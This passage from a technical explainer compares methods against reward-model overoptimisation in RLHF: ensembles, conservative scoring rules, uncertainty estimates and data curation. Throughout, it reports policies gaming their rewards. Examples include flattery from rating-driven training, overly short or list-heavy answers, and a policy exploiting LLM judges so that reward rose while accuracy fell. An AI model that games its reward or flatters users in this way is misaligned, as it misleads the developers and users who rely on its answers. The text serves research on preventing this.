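New prompts do not always harm the policy, but they may not help it either. Bai and colleagues added 369,000 prompts written by a language model to 137,000 from their existing dataset, and the policy learned from both kinds with about the same efficiency. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding 5 million prompts to the original 1 million did not improve the policy. The researchers then kept only new prompts on which the reward model gave low scores, reasoning that these were harder and less open to exploitation.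 This filter reduces the risk from overrated answers, but a low score may mean that the reward model fails to recognise a good answer.

### When training on chat improves maths and code

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, report what looks like the opposite of the Nemotron-Cascade result. They trained a small language model, Qwen3 4B Base, on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer or from a public 8-billion-parameter reward model that never saw the correct answer. The table gives scores in per cent. MATH500 contains competition problems, AIME covers the 2024 to 2026 exams, HumanEval tests programming, and the last column is a win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, adjusted for length:

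| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths prompts, rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat prompts improved maths and programming almost as much as training on maths did. An analysis of the MATH500 answers found fewer reasoning errors, so the gain did not come only from better formatting.

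In the last row, the reward model scored answers to chat prompts, which are within its domain, and the policy's improvement carried over to maths. The row therefore doesn't show that a reward model works outside its domain. Nemotron-Cascade reports the same effect. After the reward-model stage, which used no maths or programming prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME25 rose from 71.6% to 75.1%, and its score on a programming benchmark rose from 56.7% to 67.3%.

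The two studies' results differ only for maths prompts scored by a reward model, which helped in one and hurt in the other. Their policies started from very different levels. Yin and colleagues began with a model that scored 7.7% on AIME, and a rough signal can improve such a model. Even training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%. Wang and colleagues began with models that had already learned from many worked solutions, so they had more skill to lose from a misleading score. Yin and colleagues also found the rule slightly better on AIME, and training on maths prompts with the reward model barely raised the score on OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems (38.7% to 38.8%).

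The amount of optimisation also differed. Yin and colleagues trained on about 61,000 answers (60 rounds of 1,024), while the final Nemotron-Cascade recipe used roughly 820,000 (about 800 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt). Neither used a KL penalty in its main runs. Yin and colleagues' shorter runs may have ended before the reward model's errors did much harm, which could also explain their good results from reward models with only 3 and 4 billion parameters. Their public reward model may also have seen more maths in training than NVIDIA's had. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

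#### A bound that assumes correct rewards

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, offer a theory of how a policy generalizes to new prompts. They assume that the true reward of every answer is available and that it is linear, r = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed vector of features. After training on n prompts, the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy on new prompts is of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves it. Ordinary gradient ascent adds a term that shrinks with the number of steps T as T^(−1/4).

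The bound depends on feature coverage. The answers to the training prompts must vary in enough directions of the feature space that, as n grows, the part of any new answer's features outside those directions becomes negligible. If accuracy about chemistry has its own direction and every prompt is about history, the policy gets no signal about chemistry, however many prompts are used. If chat prompts cover most of what makes a maths answer good, the theory would predict the kind of transfer that Yin and colleagues observed.

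But the theory does not account for errors in the reward model. If the scores are wrong, good coverage could also help the policy generalize the wrong behaviour to new prompts. Training only on prompts within the reward model's domain makes the scores more reliable but may reduce coverage, and the bound does not show how to balance the two.

### Is overoptimisation a problem of measurement or of generalisation?

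In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls overoptimisation a problem of measurement, while Eisenstein and colleagues and Yang and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift. They are partly describing different models, since Lambert means that the policy has generalised and the others mean that the reward model has failed to generalise. Lambert also lists overfitting of the reward model among the possible sources of error, but leaves open which of them cause the failures.

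If the reward model is wrong only because it has never seen answers like the policy's new ones, labelling some of them should help. But if the labels themselves favour the wrong thing, training on more of them will reproduce the same fault.

Gao et al. show a clear case of failed generalisation. Their gold reward model defined what counted as good and supplied every label without error, so the later fall in gold reward must come from what the proxy reward models failed to learn. The fall was smaller with larger proxies and more labels. The collapses that Wang and colleagues saw on unfamiliar prompts also fit this explanation.

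The textbook's illustration is a graph from an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained a policy with one reward model and measured it with another. Each reward model was trained on half of a preference dataset. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. A systematic fault in the labels would affect both halves alike, so it can't explain why the two models' scores diverged.

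The flattery in GPT-4o is better described as a measurement problem. The ratings came from the same users and product that the update was for, and many people like agreement, so a reward model could predict those ratings accurately and still encourage flattery. Eisenstein and colleagues report a similar case. They trained policies to keep summaries consistent with the source, and the policies wrote summaries that were too short. A very short summary contains little that could contradict the article, so its high consistency score can be accurate even if the summary is poor.

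Choosing familiar prompts did not prevent every problem with Nemotron-Cascade. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions such as word limits, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 66.3% to 45.5% during the reward-model stage. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and strict obedience to such constraints. They think a stronger reward model might resolve the conflict, so the labels may not be the only cause. They added a later training stage in which a program checked the constraints, and the finished model scored 83.7%.

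## Do ensembles of reward models help?

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines their scores into one. Reward models trained on the same preference pairs with different random seeds often differ in which answer they score highest, so when one member overrates an answer, the others may score it accurately. Combining the scores doesn't help if every member overrates the answer. Yang and colleagues averaged three reward models as a baseline, which was more accurate than a single model on all their test sets. Policy training is a harder test because it pushes the policy toward answers that the ensemble overrates.

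### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules. If k reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k, the rules are

mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum: R = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalised: R = mean − w · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and w is the penalty weight. A weight of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments, though many other values also did well. With that weight, two sets of scores from three reward models give these results:

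| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.9, −1.5 | 0.20 | −1.5 | −0.53 |
| 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

In the first row, a policy trained only on the first reward model would get a reward of 1.2. The third model's low score brings the mean down to 0.20, and the other two rules give the answer a negative score. If the answer in the second row is bad, all three models overrate it by about the same amount, so its score stays near 1.2 under every rule.

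The minimum and the variance penalty are conservative rules because, unlike the mean, they lower an answer's score when the models disagree. If three models score an answer 6, 0 and 0, the mean is 2, so one badly mistaken model can still push the policy towards that answer. The minimum is 0 and the penalised score is −2. However, conservative rules also reject good answers that one model underrates.

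Conservative rules also require the members' scores to share a zero point, which pairwise training does not provide. Suppose model A gives two answers 1.0 and 0.0, and model B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The first answer has the higher minimum, 0.4 to 0.0. If B's arbitrary constant C(x) for this prompt were 10 lower, its scores would be −9.6 and −9.4. Both minimums would then come from B, and the second answer would win. The first answer would still have the higher mean, because both means would fall by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore penalised the squared sum of each pair's scores during training. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, describes this step as crucial but often overlooked.

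### Results with a gold model's labels

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold standard, a public 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels in half of the experiments. Each ensemble had five reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five were built from the same model in Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained on the same 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the random seed, which set the scalar head's starting values and the order of the data.

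The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. Choosing answers by the ensemble's score raised the final gold reward above the average for single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. The conservative rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but using the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All five members had learned from the same flipped labels, which may have given them some shared errors that averaging could not remove.

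The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which limited the policy's improvement. Ensembles kept their advantage with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and with different amounts of training data, so their benefit adds to the gains from larger models and more labels.

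### Results with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensemble from their 25 reward models for each task and size. In one kind, each member came from a separate pretraining run, while in the other, all five shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences.

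One experiment used reward models with 3 billion parameters to choose summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-n sampling. Summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for an average single model. Separate pretraining therefore improved on a single model by more than twice as much as varying only the fine-tuning seed, but it is expensive because a developer has to pretrain a language model five times.

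The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, the minimum generally did worse than the other rules, and conservative rules did slightly better only on summaries scored by the smaller reward models. The researchers also tried the median, which would give the first answer in the table above a score of 0.9 because it ignores the third model's low score as an outlier. A conservative rule would lower the answer's combined score because of that disagreement.

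In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the reward used to train the policy kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, but also often with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model. It happened least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, and then only when those members had 220 million parameters. When the policy was trained to write factually consistent summaries, both kinds of ensemble helped little. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this is because every member rewarded the same easy strategy of writing less.

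#### Errors that every member shared

The researchers then examined how training had changed the policies' outputs. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the labelled answers were lists. After training against a separately pretrained ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists, and training against three of the five members individually gave the same result. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. In one example from the dialogue task, every ensemble member gave an above-average score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

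These faults seem to have two origins. Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more, so the members learned a real tendency in the labels and the policy exaggerated it. But lists were about equally common among chosen and rejected answers, so the members must have learned to favour them in some other way, perhaps from similar pretraining or from other features that lists tend to have.

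#### An evaluator with the same blind spots

The larger T5 model had learned from the same preferences as the reward models it was checking, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those preferences, to choose between the trained policy's answer and the starting policy's. They collected eight judgments for each order of the two answers and took the majority. Ensembles again did better than single reward models. But PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases of overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, with the win rate falling as the KL divergence grew, which meant the T5 model had overstated the policies' success.

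### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Both studies found that ensembles improve on single reward models. Coste and colleagues report that conservative rules, with a small KL penalty where necessary, eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles only reduce it.

The labels explain much of this. When a gold model provides every label and also judges the result, its biases count as correct. If the 7-billion-parameter gold model gave lists high scores, a policy that wrote only lists would look successful. The 25% of labels that were flipped were also chosen at random, so the errors did not consistently favour any style. Human labels can consistently favour length or copying, and every ensemble member will learn that bias.

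Eisenstein and colleagues also optimised harder, training a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of KL penalty. Coste and colleagues followed the reward and the KL divergence during runs of 3,000 steps, which may have been too short for a policy to find the highest-scoring answers available at a given KL divergence. With more training, errors shared by all the ensemble members might have appeared.

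The size of the reward model may also matter. A model with 44 million parameters probably makes many errors that depend on the seed, so an ensemble has more to correct. That would fit the slight advantage that conservative rules had with small T5 models, but neither study isolated the effect of size.

### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose each member's error has variance V, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the mean of k members then has variance

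V · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The second term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the first does not. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the expected gold reward was 1.25 with one reward model and 1.77 with a perfect one. An ensemble of five with independent errors would reach 1.61. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, five members would reach only 1.40, and even an unlimited number would reach 1.44.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version for policies that exactly maximise the ensemble's mean score minus a KL penalty. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from a distribution, such as the possible results of one training procedure. Let r̄ be the average score over that distribution. As the number n of reward models grows, the gold reward of the trained policy converges to that of a policy trained on r̄, with an error of order 1/√n. The proof uses their earlier bound,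 which is proportional to the root-mean-square difference in scores. The mean of n independent scores typically lies within about 1/√n standard deviations of r̄, so quadrupling the number of reward models halves the bound.

If the reward models' errors average to zero across training runs, their expected reward r̄ equals the gold reward, and a large enough ensemble trains the policy the developer wants. But if every run produces the same error, r̄ contains it, and adding members brings the policy closer to a wrong target.

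The earlier example, in which the starting model gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time and a good one otherwise, shows both cases. Suppose half of all training runs produce a reward model that scores the bad answer 2 and half produce one that scores it −2, so the errors cancel on average. With a KL weight of 0.1, a policy trained on one such reward model loses 0.48 of gold reward on average. A policy trained on an ensemble of five loses only about 0.03, nearly all of it from the 1 in 32 ensembles whose members all score the bad answer 2. If every training run produces a reward model that scores the bad answer 2, the loss stays at 0.96 however many members the ensemble has.

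The theorem covers the mean but not the conservative rules, and the researchers did not test it on real ensembles. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained network satisfies the theorem's assumption of independent draws, but r̄ then includes any bias that all the copies get from that network. Averaging models from different pretraining runs can cancel some of that bias, which fits the higher win rate that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

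Even models from different companies can share exploitable errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 policy on school maths problems without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the average log probability that four language models gave to "Yes" when judging a solution. One judge was the Qwen3 policy itself, and the others were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral families. This ensemble was more varied than most, and averaging made the reward smoother than a single judge's. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the policy learned to exploit the judges, and the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell. These were prompted judges, not reward models fine-tuned on preference labels, so their errors may be of a different kind.

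### Agreement on unfamiliar answers

A conservative rule treats disagreement among the reward models as a sign of error. This is reasonable near the training data, where the models have learned the easy cases from the labels and disagree about the close ones. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from the training data, because all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Policy training can move answers that far from the data.

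The earlier two-feature reward model, a·c + b·l, gives an example. The training data require only that the weights on correctness and length add up to 2. Take three members with weights (1, 1), (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). All three give the same score to any answer whose c and l are equal. Suppose the policy writes an answer that is wrong and extremely long, with c = −2 and l = 10. The members score it 8, 6.8 and 9.2, so the mean is 8, the minimum 6.8 and the penalised score 7.5. A good answer with c = 1 and l = 1 scores only 2, so the bad answer wins under every rule. If only correctness matters and its true weight is 2, the bad answer's correct score is −4. The members disagree more about the bad answer than about the good one, but their scores for it differ by at most 2.4, while every score is at least 10.8 too high.

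Reward models in an ensemble can also disagree more about answers that are closer to their training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. They started from three versions of the policy, which earlier DPO training had constrained to stay near the original model with different strengths. The most constrained version gave the answers closest to the reward models' training data, as measured by the angle between the backbone's vectors. Yet the reward models disagreed most about these answers, with an average standard deviation of 2.09, compared with 1.80 for the least constrained version. Three starting points are too few to establish a trend, and because the training data were general chat, even the closest maths answers may have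 been far from them.

### Estimates that measure distance

Another approach is to measure how far an answer lies from the labelled ones. The energy score, which had modest success in detecting translated text, is a crude version that uses only the scores themselves. A Bayesian linear head does it more directly. It keeps one scalar head but works out how precisely the training pairs determine the head's weights in each direction. If z is the backbone's vector for an answer, the version in *RewardUQ* estimates the uncertainty as

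u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. H has large values in directions where chosen and rejected answers often differed, so those directions add little uncertainty, while directions where they never differed add a lot.

In the two-feature example, suppose there are 100 training pairs, each with a difference of (1, 1), and λ = 1. For a head with weights (1, 1), the results are:

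| Answer (c, l) | Score | Uncertainty u | Score minus u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer (1, 1) | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Wrong and extremely long (−2, 10) | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Short and very accurate (3, −1) | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |

Subtracting the uncertainty now rejects the long, wrong answer, which the ensemble could not do. But it also rejects the short, accurate one, because the labels contain just as little evidence about it. Uncertainty estimates cannot show whether an unfamiliar answer is good, so finding out requires new labels.

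The calculation also assumes that unfamiliar text produces an unfamiliar vector. A backbone fine-tuned to separate chosen from rejected answers may discard the features that distinguish unfamiliar answers from familiar ones. SNGP, a method for ordinary classifiers, is designed to prevent this. It limits how much each layer can stretch its input, so that the last layer roughly preserves the distances between inputs. It then adds an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs as well as an ensemble of separate networks does, with little more computation than running one network.

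Preserving distances does not help every method. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) added the same limit on stretching to ensembles and to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to produce variation. Distances were better preserved, but the rank correlation between the uncertainty estimates and the true risk of error changed by only 0.00 to −0.03. In these methods the uncertainty comes from disagreement, and preserving distances better does not make the members disagree more where errors are more likely. Neither of these sources tested reward models.

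#### Tests on current reward models

*RewardUQ* compared four methods on reward models built from Qwen3 and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The methods were an ensemble of small network heads on a frozen backbone, an ensemble of LoRA models, dropout in an implicit reward model, and the Bayesian linear head. Each method gives each answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval around r. A method counts as confident about a pair if the two answers' intervals do not overlap.

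To rank the methods, the researchers combined accuracy W, the share of pairs that a method got confidently right (T) and the share it got confidently wrong (F):

T / [W + 0.2(1 − W)] − F / [(1 − W) + 0.2W]

For example, a method scores 0.46 if it has 80% accuracy, is confidently right on 50% of pairs, and is confidently wrong on 5%. If it is confidently wrong on 15% instead, the score falls to 0.18.

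No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian head did best in most, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Both rely on a frozen backbone, and both did much better when that backbone came from an existing reward model. When the backbone was plain Qwen3, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better because they could adapt it. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method, though the benefit of size diminished as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. They tested on RewardBench and deliberately left out policy training, so the ranking is little evidence of which method would hold up best when policy training exploits a reward model's errors.

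Other recent work builds a distance or reliability measure into a single reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to compress each answer into a small set of features relevant to preference. It then flags answers whose features are outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the data normally vary in each direction. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gets an uncertainty estimate from one model without lowering its accuracy on RewardBench.

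*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets an interval around each score based on the errors on held-out labelled data. During reinforcement learning, the method gives less weight to answers with wide intervals. In the paper's main example, an unusual answer with a wrongly high reward gets a wide interval, so it has almost no influence on the policy. But the standard guarantee for conformal intervals assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the held-out data, and policy training breaks that assumption.

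### Cheaper ensembles

Running five separate reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of one. Three alternatives cut this cost. If M is the number of parameters in the backbone, L the number in a scalar head and A the number in a set of LoRA matrices, the costs of k members compare as follows:

| Version | Parameters in memory | Backbone passes per answer | Can measure disagreement |
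|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | k | Yes |
| Several heads on one backbone | M + kL | 1 | Yes |
| LoRA members | M + k(L + A) | k | Yes |
| Averaged weights | M + L | 1 | No |

Three separate models with 7-billion-parameter backbones have about 21 billion parameters in total, while three heads on one shared backbone add only a few thousand to the original 7 billion. LoRA ensemble members save memory, but each one changes the backbone's calculations, so each must still process the answer separately.

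#### Several heads

Ahmed and colleagues put three reward heads on one backbone with 1.3 billion parameters, trained the backbone and heads together, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. A policy trained on this reward with reinforcement learning reached about the same gold reward as one trained on three full reward models, while using less memory and time. The gold reward came from a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and results were averaged over three seeds.

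The success is a little surprising, since the heads can differ only in how they map the same vector to a reward. Gleave and Irving had earlier found, working on summaries, that such heads improved calibration but that their disagreement was only weakly related to actual errors. Ahmed and colleagues think their results may differ because their instructions were more open-ended. They also suggest that taking the minimum across heads helps by making the reward pessimistic, even though the reward is then technically miscalibrated. Using more than three heads did not seem to help.

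#### LoRA members

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared all three versions that keep separate scores, using reward models built from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. LoRA alone did poorly because the backbone had never learned to score answers, so the researchers first trained the whole backbone with several heads on part of the preference data, then trained a separate set of LoRA matrices for each ensemble member on the rest.

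In best-of-n sampling, the LoRA ensemble and the ensemble of separate models had the best win rates, as judged by GPT-4. In reinforcement learning, the LoRA ensemble did best. Its policy scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.20 for the ensemble with several heads, but each score had a margin of error of about 0.1. The paper also lists a score of 4.16 for separate models but says that three separate models were too large to use in reinforcement learning, so it is unclear what that score represents. Using the mean of the ensemble's rewards worked about as well as a conservative rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

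Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensemble members were too alike for their disagreement to be a good warning of unreliable rewards. To make the members more diverse, they stacked one of the LoRA matrices from each member into a single large matrix and trained the ensemble to increase the number of independent directions in it. If all the members are identical, the stacked matrix has no more independent directions than one member's matrix. This number is hard to optimise, so the training loss used the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, instead.

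A five-member LoRA ensemble with added diversity, built on Llama 2 7B, predicted human preferences with 72.0% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. It had only 1.25% as many trainable parameters as the base model has in total. On a smaller model, accuracy was 69.7% with or without the added diversity.

The more important difference appeared in policy training on Reddit summaries. The ordinary ensemble's disagreement rose steeply early in training, while answers were still improving, so it could not be used to distinguish good answers from overoptimised ones. The diverse ensemble's disagreement rose more gradually. But a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimised badly, and Zhai and colleagues prevented this only by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. They acknowledge that the penalty also discourages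 good but unfamiliar answers.

In this experiment and that of Coste and colleagues, conservative rules for combining scores helped most clearly when the reward models were small, a gold model wrote the labels and optimisation was heavy. In tests with human labels and larger reward models, taking the mean usually worked about as well.

#### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores, so only one model has to be run. When two reward models start from the same pretrained network, a model built from a weighted average of their parameters is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. To make the members differ, they varied the data order, the learning rate, the dropout and the stage of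 supervised fine-tuning from which each member started. They trained the head first, with the backbone frozen, to avoid distorting the features.

With 25% of the training labels flipped, the averaged model agreed with fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of the same members did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies. A simplified model in the paper suggests why. It assumes that a training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. Averaging scores then gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to p², because the feature has to survive in both the backbone and the head. If a useful feature appears in 90% of runs and a memorised one in 10%, the useful feature has 9 times the weight of the memorised one in an ensemble and 81 times its weight in the averaged model.

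In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, averaging the weights of several reward models delayed the collapse in quality. The best policy was trained with an average of six reward models, and its summaries beat those of a policy trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not improve peak quality. Averaging the weights of two models also gave better results than averaging their scores, as an ordinary ensemble does, but this comparison is limited because resource limits kept the ensembles to two members. The same language model labelled the training pairs and judged the summaries, so the evaluation could not reveal faults in that model's preferences.

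Averaging the members' weights gives no measure of their disagreement, so a developer cannot use disagreement to score responses conservatively. The members also have to share their pretraining, which rules out the source of variety that helped most in the T5 experiments. The averaged model also keeps, at full strength, any bias that every member learns, such as a preference for longer summaries.

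## Which changes to the training data help?

Averaging reward models doesn't remove errors that they all learn from the same labels, so removing those errors usually requires different training data. Developers have tried collecting more pairs, correcting labels, adding pairs for which a shortcut leads to the wrong choice, and labelling a policy's answers during its training. Each remedy addresses a particular cause of error, so success with one kind of distribution shift is weak evidence that the remedy will help with another.

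### More data and cleaner labels

More labels helped Gao and colleagues, whose labels contained no errors, but public preference data are much less reliable. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In an experiment with an early version of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than one trained on their small initial dataset. Adding more curated pairs kept improving the model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 1.8% of the curated mixture, about 290,000 pairs, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

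The curation had two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled a larger set after seeing similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the larger set and looked for human-checked pairs that it ranked wrongly or with little confidence. They fetched eight similar pairs from the pool to label next for each wrongly ranked pair, and one for a pair ranked correctly with 90% confidence. They repeated this cycle eight times. The second stage involved no people and supplied most of the final 26 million pairs. A pair stayed in the data without further checks if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label, and otherwise the language models decided.

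Human checking helped most. In a test of one cycle, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points. Annotators also did better with tools and guidelines. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, while those who could also use search engines, run code and consult written guidelines for each pair raised it to 74.2.

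A checker is most useful when its mistakes differ from those already in the labels. Suppose 25% of the labels are wrong, and a checker whose errors are independent of the labeller's is right 80% of the time. Keeping only the pairs where the checker agrees with the label leaves 65% of the data, and 7.7% of the remaining labels are wrong. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the original labeller, the filter removes none of them. Many public labels came from language models, which may be why language models alone improved them so little.

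Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put them back, which improved the results at every stage. This step requires an accurate checker. In the example, only 57% of the reversed labels would be correct, compared with 86% if the checker were right 95% of the time. Similarly, in the second stage, a wrong label stays in the data whenever the reward model makes the same mistake.

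The curation did help with a problem it had not targeted. On the part of RM-Bench where style favours the worse answer, the developer's earlier reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3%, while the new one built on the same language model scored 86.5%. The data cannot explain all of the improvement, since a Qwen3 8B model trained on the same pairs scored 70.1%. It is also hard to say which benchmarks are out-of-distribution, because the pool includes so many public sources. Reward models in this series remained vulnerable to the targeted paraphrasing described earlier.

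A reward model can separate labelled answers by wide margins and still be unreliable on the policy's own answers. *Rufus-Air* gives a practical example of this unsolved problem. Its developers used the Qwen3 8B version as the reward model and considered prompts from three preference datasets. On HelpSteer3, the reward model separated chosen from rejected answers more widely than on the other two, by 6.7 points on average. But when they trained the policy on those prompts, its reward rose slowly, and its scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

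### Adding answers to other prompts

Adding more preference pairs of the same kind cannot separate two features that always occur together. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (robust reward model), separate such features by adding comparisons that use answers from other prompts, which requires no new labels. The method counts an answer to the prompt as better than an answer to another prompt, and counts two answers to other prompts as tied. Each prompt takes both answers from each of two other prompts, which gives 14 new comparisons, eight with a winner and six ties.

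Suppose one prompt asks why the sky is blue and another asks how to boil an egg, and labellers preferred the longer answer to each. Under the sky prompt, the method adds a comparison between the short sky answer and the long egg answer, which the short one wins. It also adds a comparison between the two egg answers, which is a tie because neither is any use. For a tie, the target probability is one half, so the loss is

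loss = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

This is lowest when the margin m is zero. In the earlier two-feature reward model, a·c + b·l, let the long sky answer have c = 1 and l = 1, and the short one c = 0 and l = 0. Both egg answers have c = −1 under the sky prompt, with l = 1 for the long one and l = 0 for the short one. The three sets of weights that the original labels could not distinguish now give different results:

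| Weights (a, b) | Probability that the long sky answer beats the short one | Probability that the short sky answer beats the long egg answer | Loss on the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.13 |

The tie adds the requirement b = 0 to the original a + b = 2, so a, the weight on correctness, must be 2.

A large network could also satisfy the new labels by checking whether answers are on topic and then preferring the longer on-topic one. This rule gets every added comparison right but still relies on length for ordinary pairs. The method therefore discourages shortcuts that ignore the prompt but can't rule them out. It also assumes that a rejected answer is still an acceptable reply to its own prompt.

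Liu, Xiong and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and a generative reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B, that chooses between two answers. Most of the added comparisons would have been too easy to teach the model anything, so the researchers ran the original reward model on a random half of these comparisons and kept those where its probability was at least 0.2 away from the target. The method reduces the need for labels, but it left 2.4 million training examples in total, more than three times the original number.

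The average score on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat pairs rose from 51.5% to 65.6% and on safety from 78.5% to 83.9%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The effect on policies was larger. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770. The win rate of policies trained by DPO on the reward models' choices rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, a method that separates length from quality in the reward head, reached 48.3%. Leaving out the ties lowered the DPO result only to 51.7%, so most of the improvement came from the comparisons between on-topic and off-topic answers.

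The researchers tested a planted shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. In best-of-n sampling, the augmented reward model favored answers with this phrase less than the ordinary one did. The method isn't tailored to this phrase, so this is a fair test of an unforeseen shortcut. But the phrase is unrelated to the prompt and is the kind of shortcut the method is meant to remove. The fall in reasoning accuracy shows that the method may not help on every kind of task.

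### Rewriting answers to change one quality

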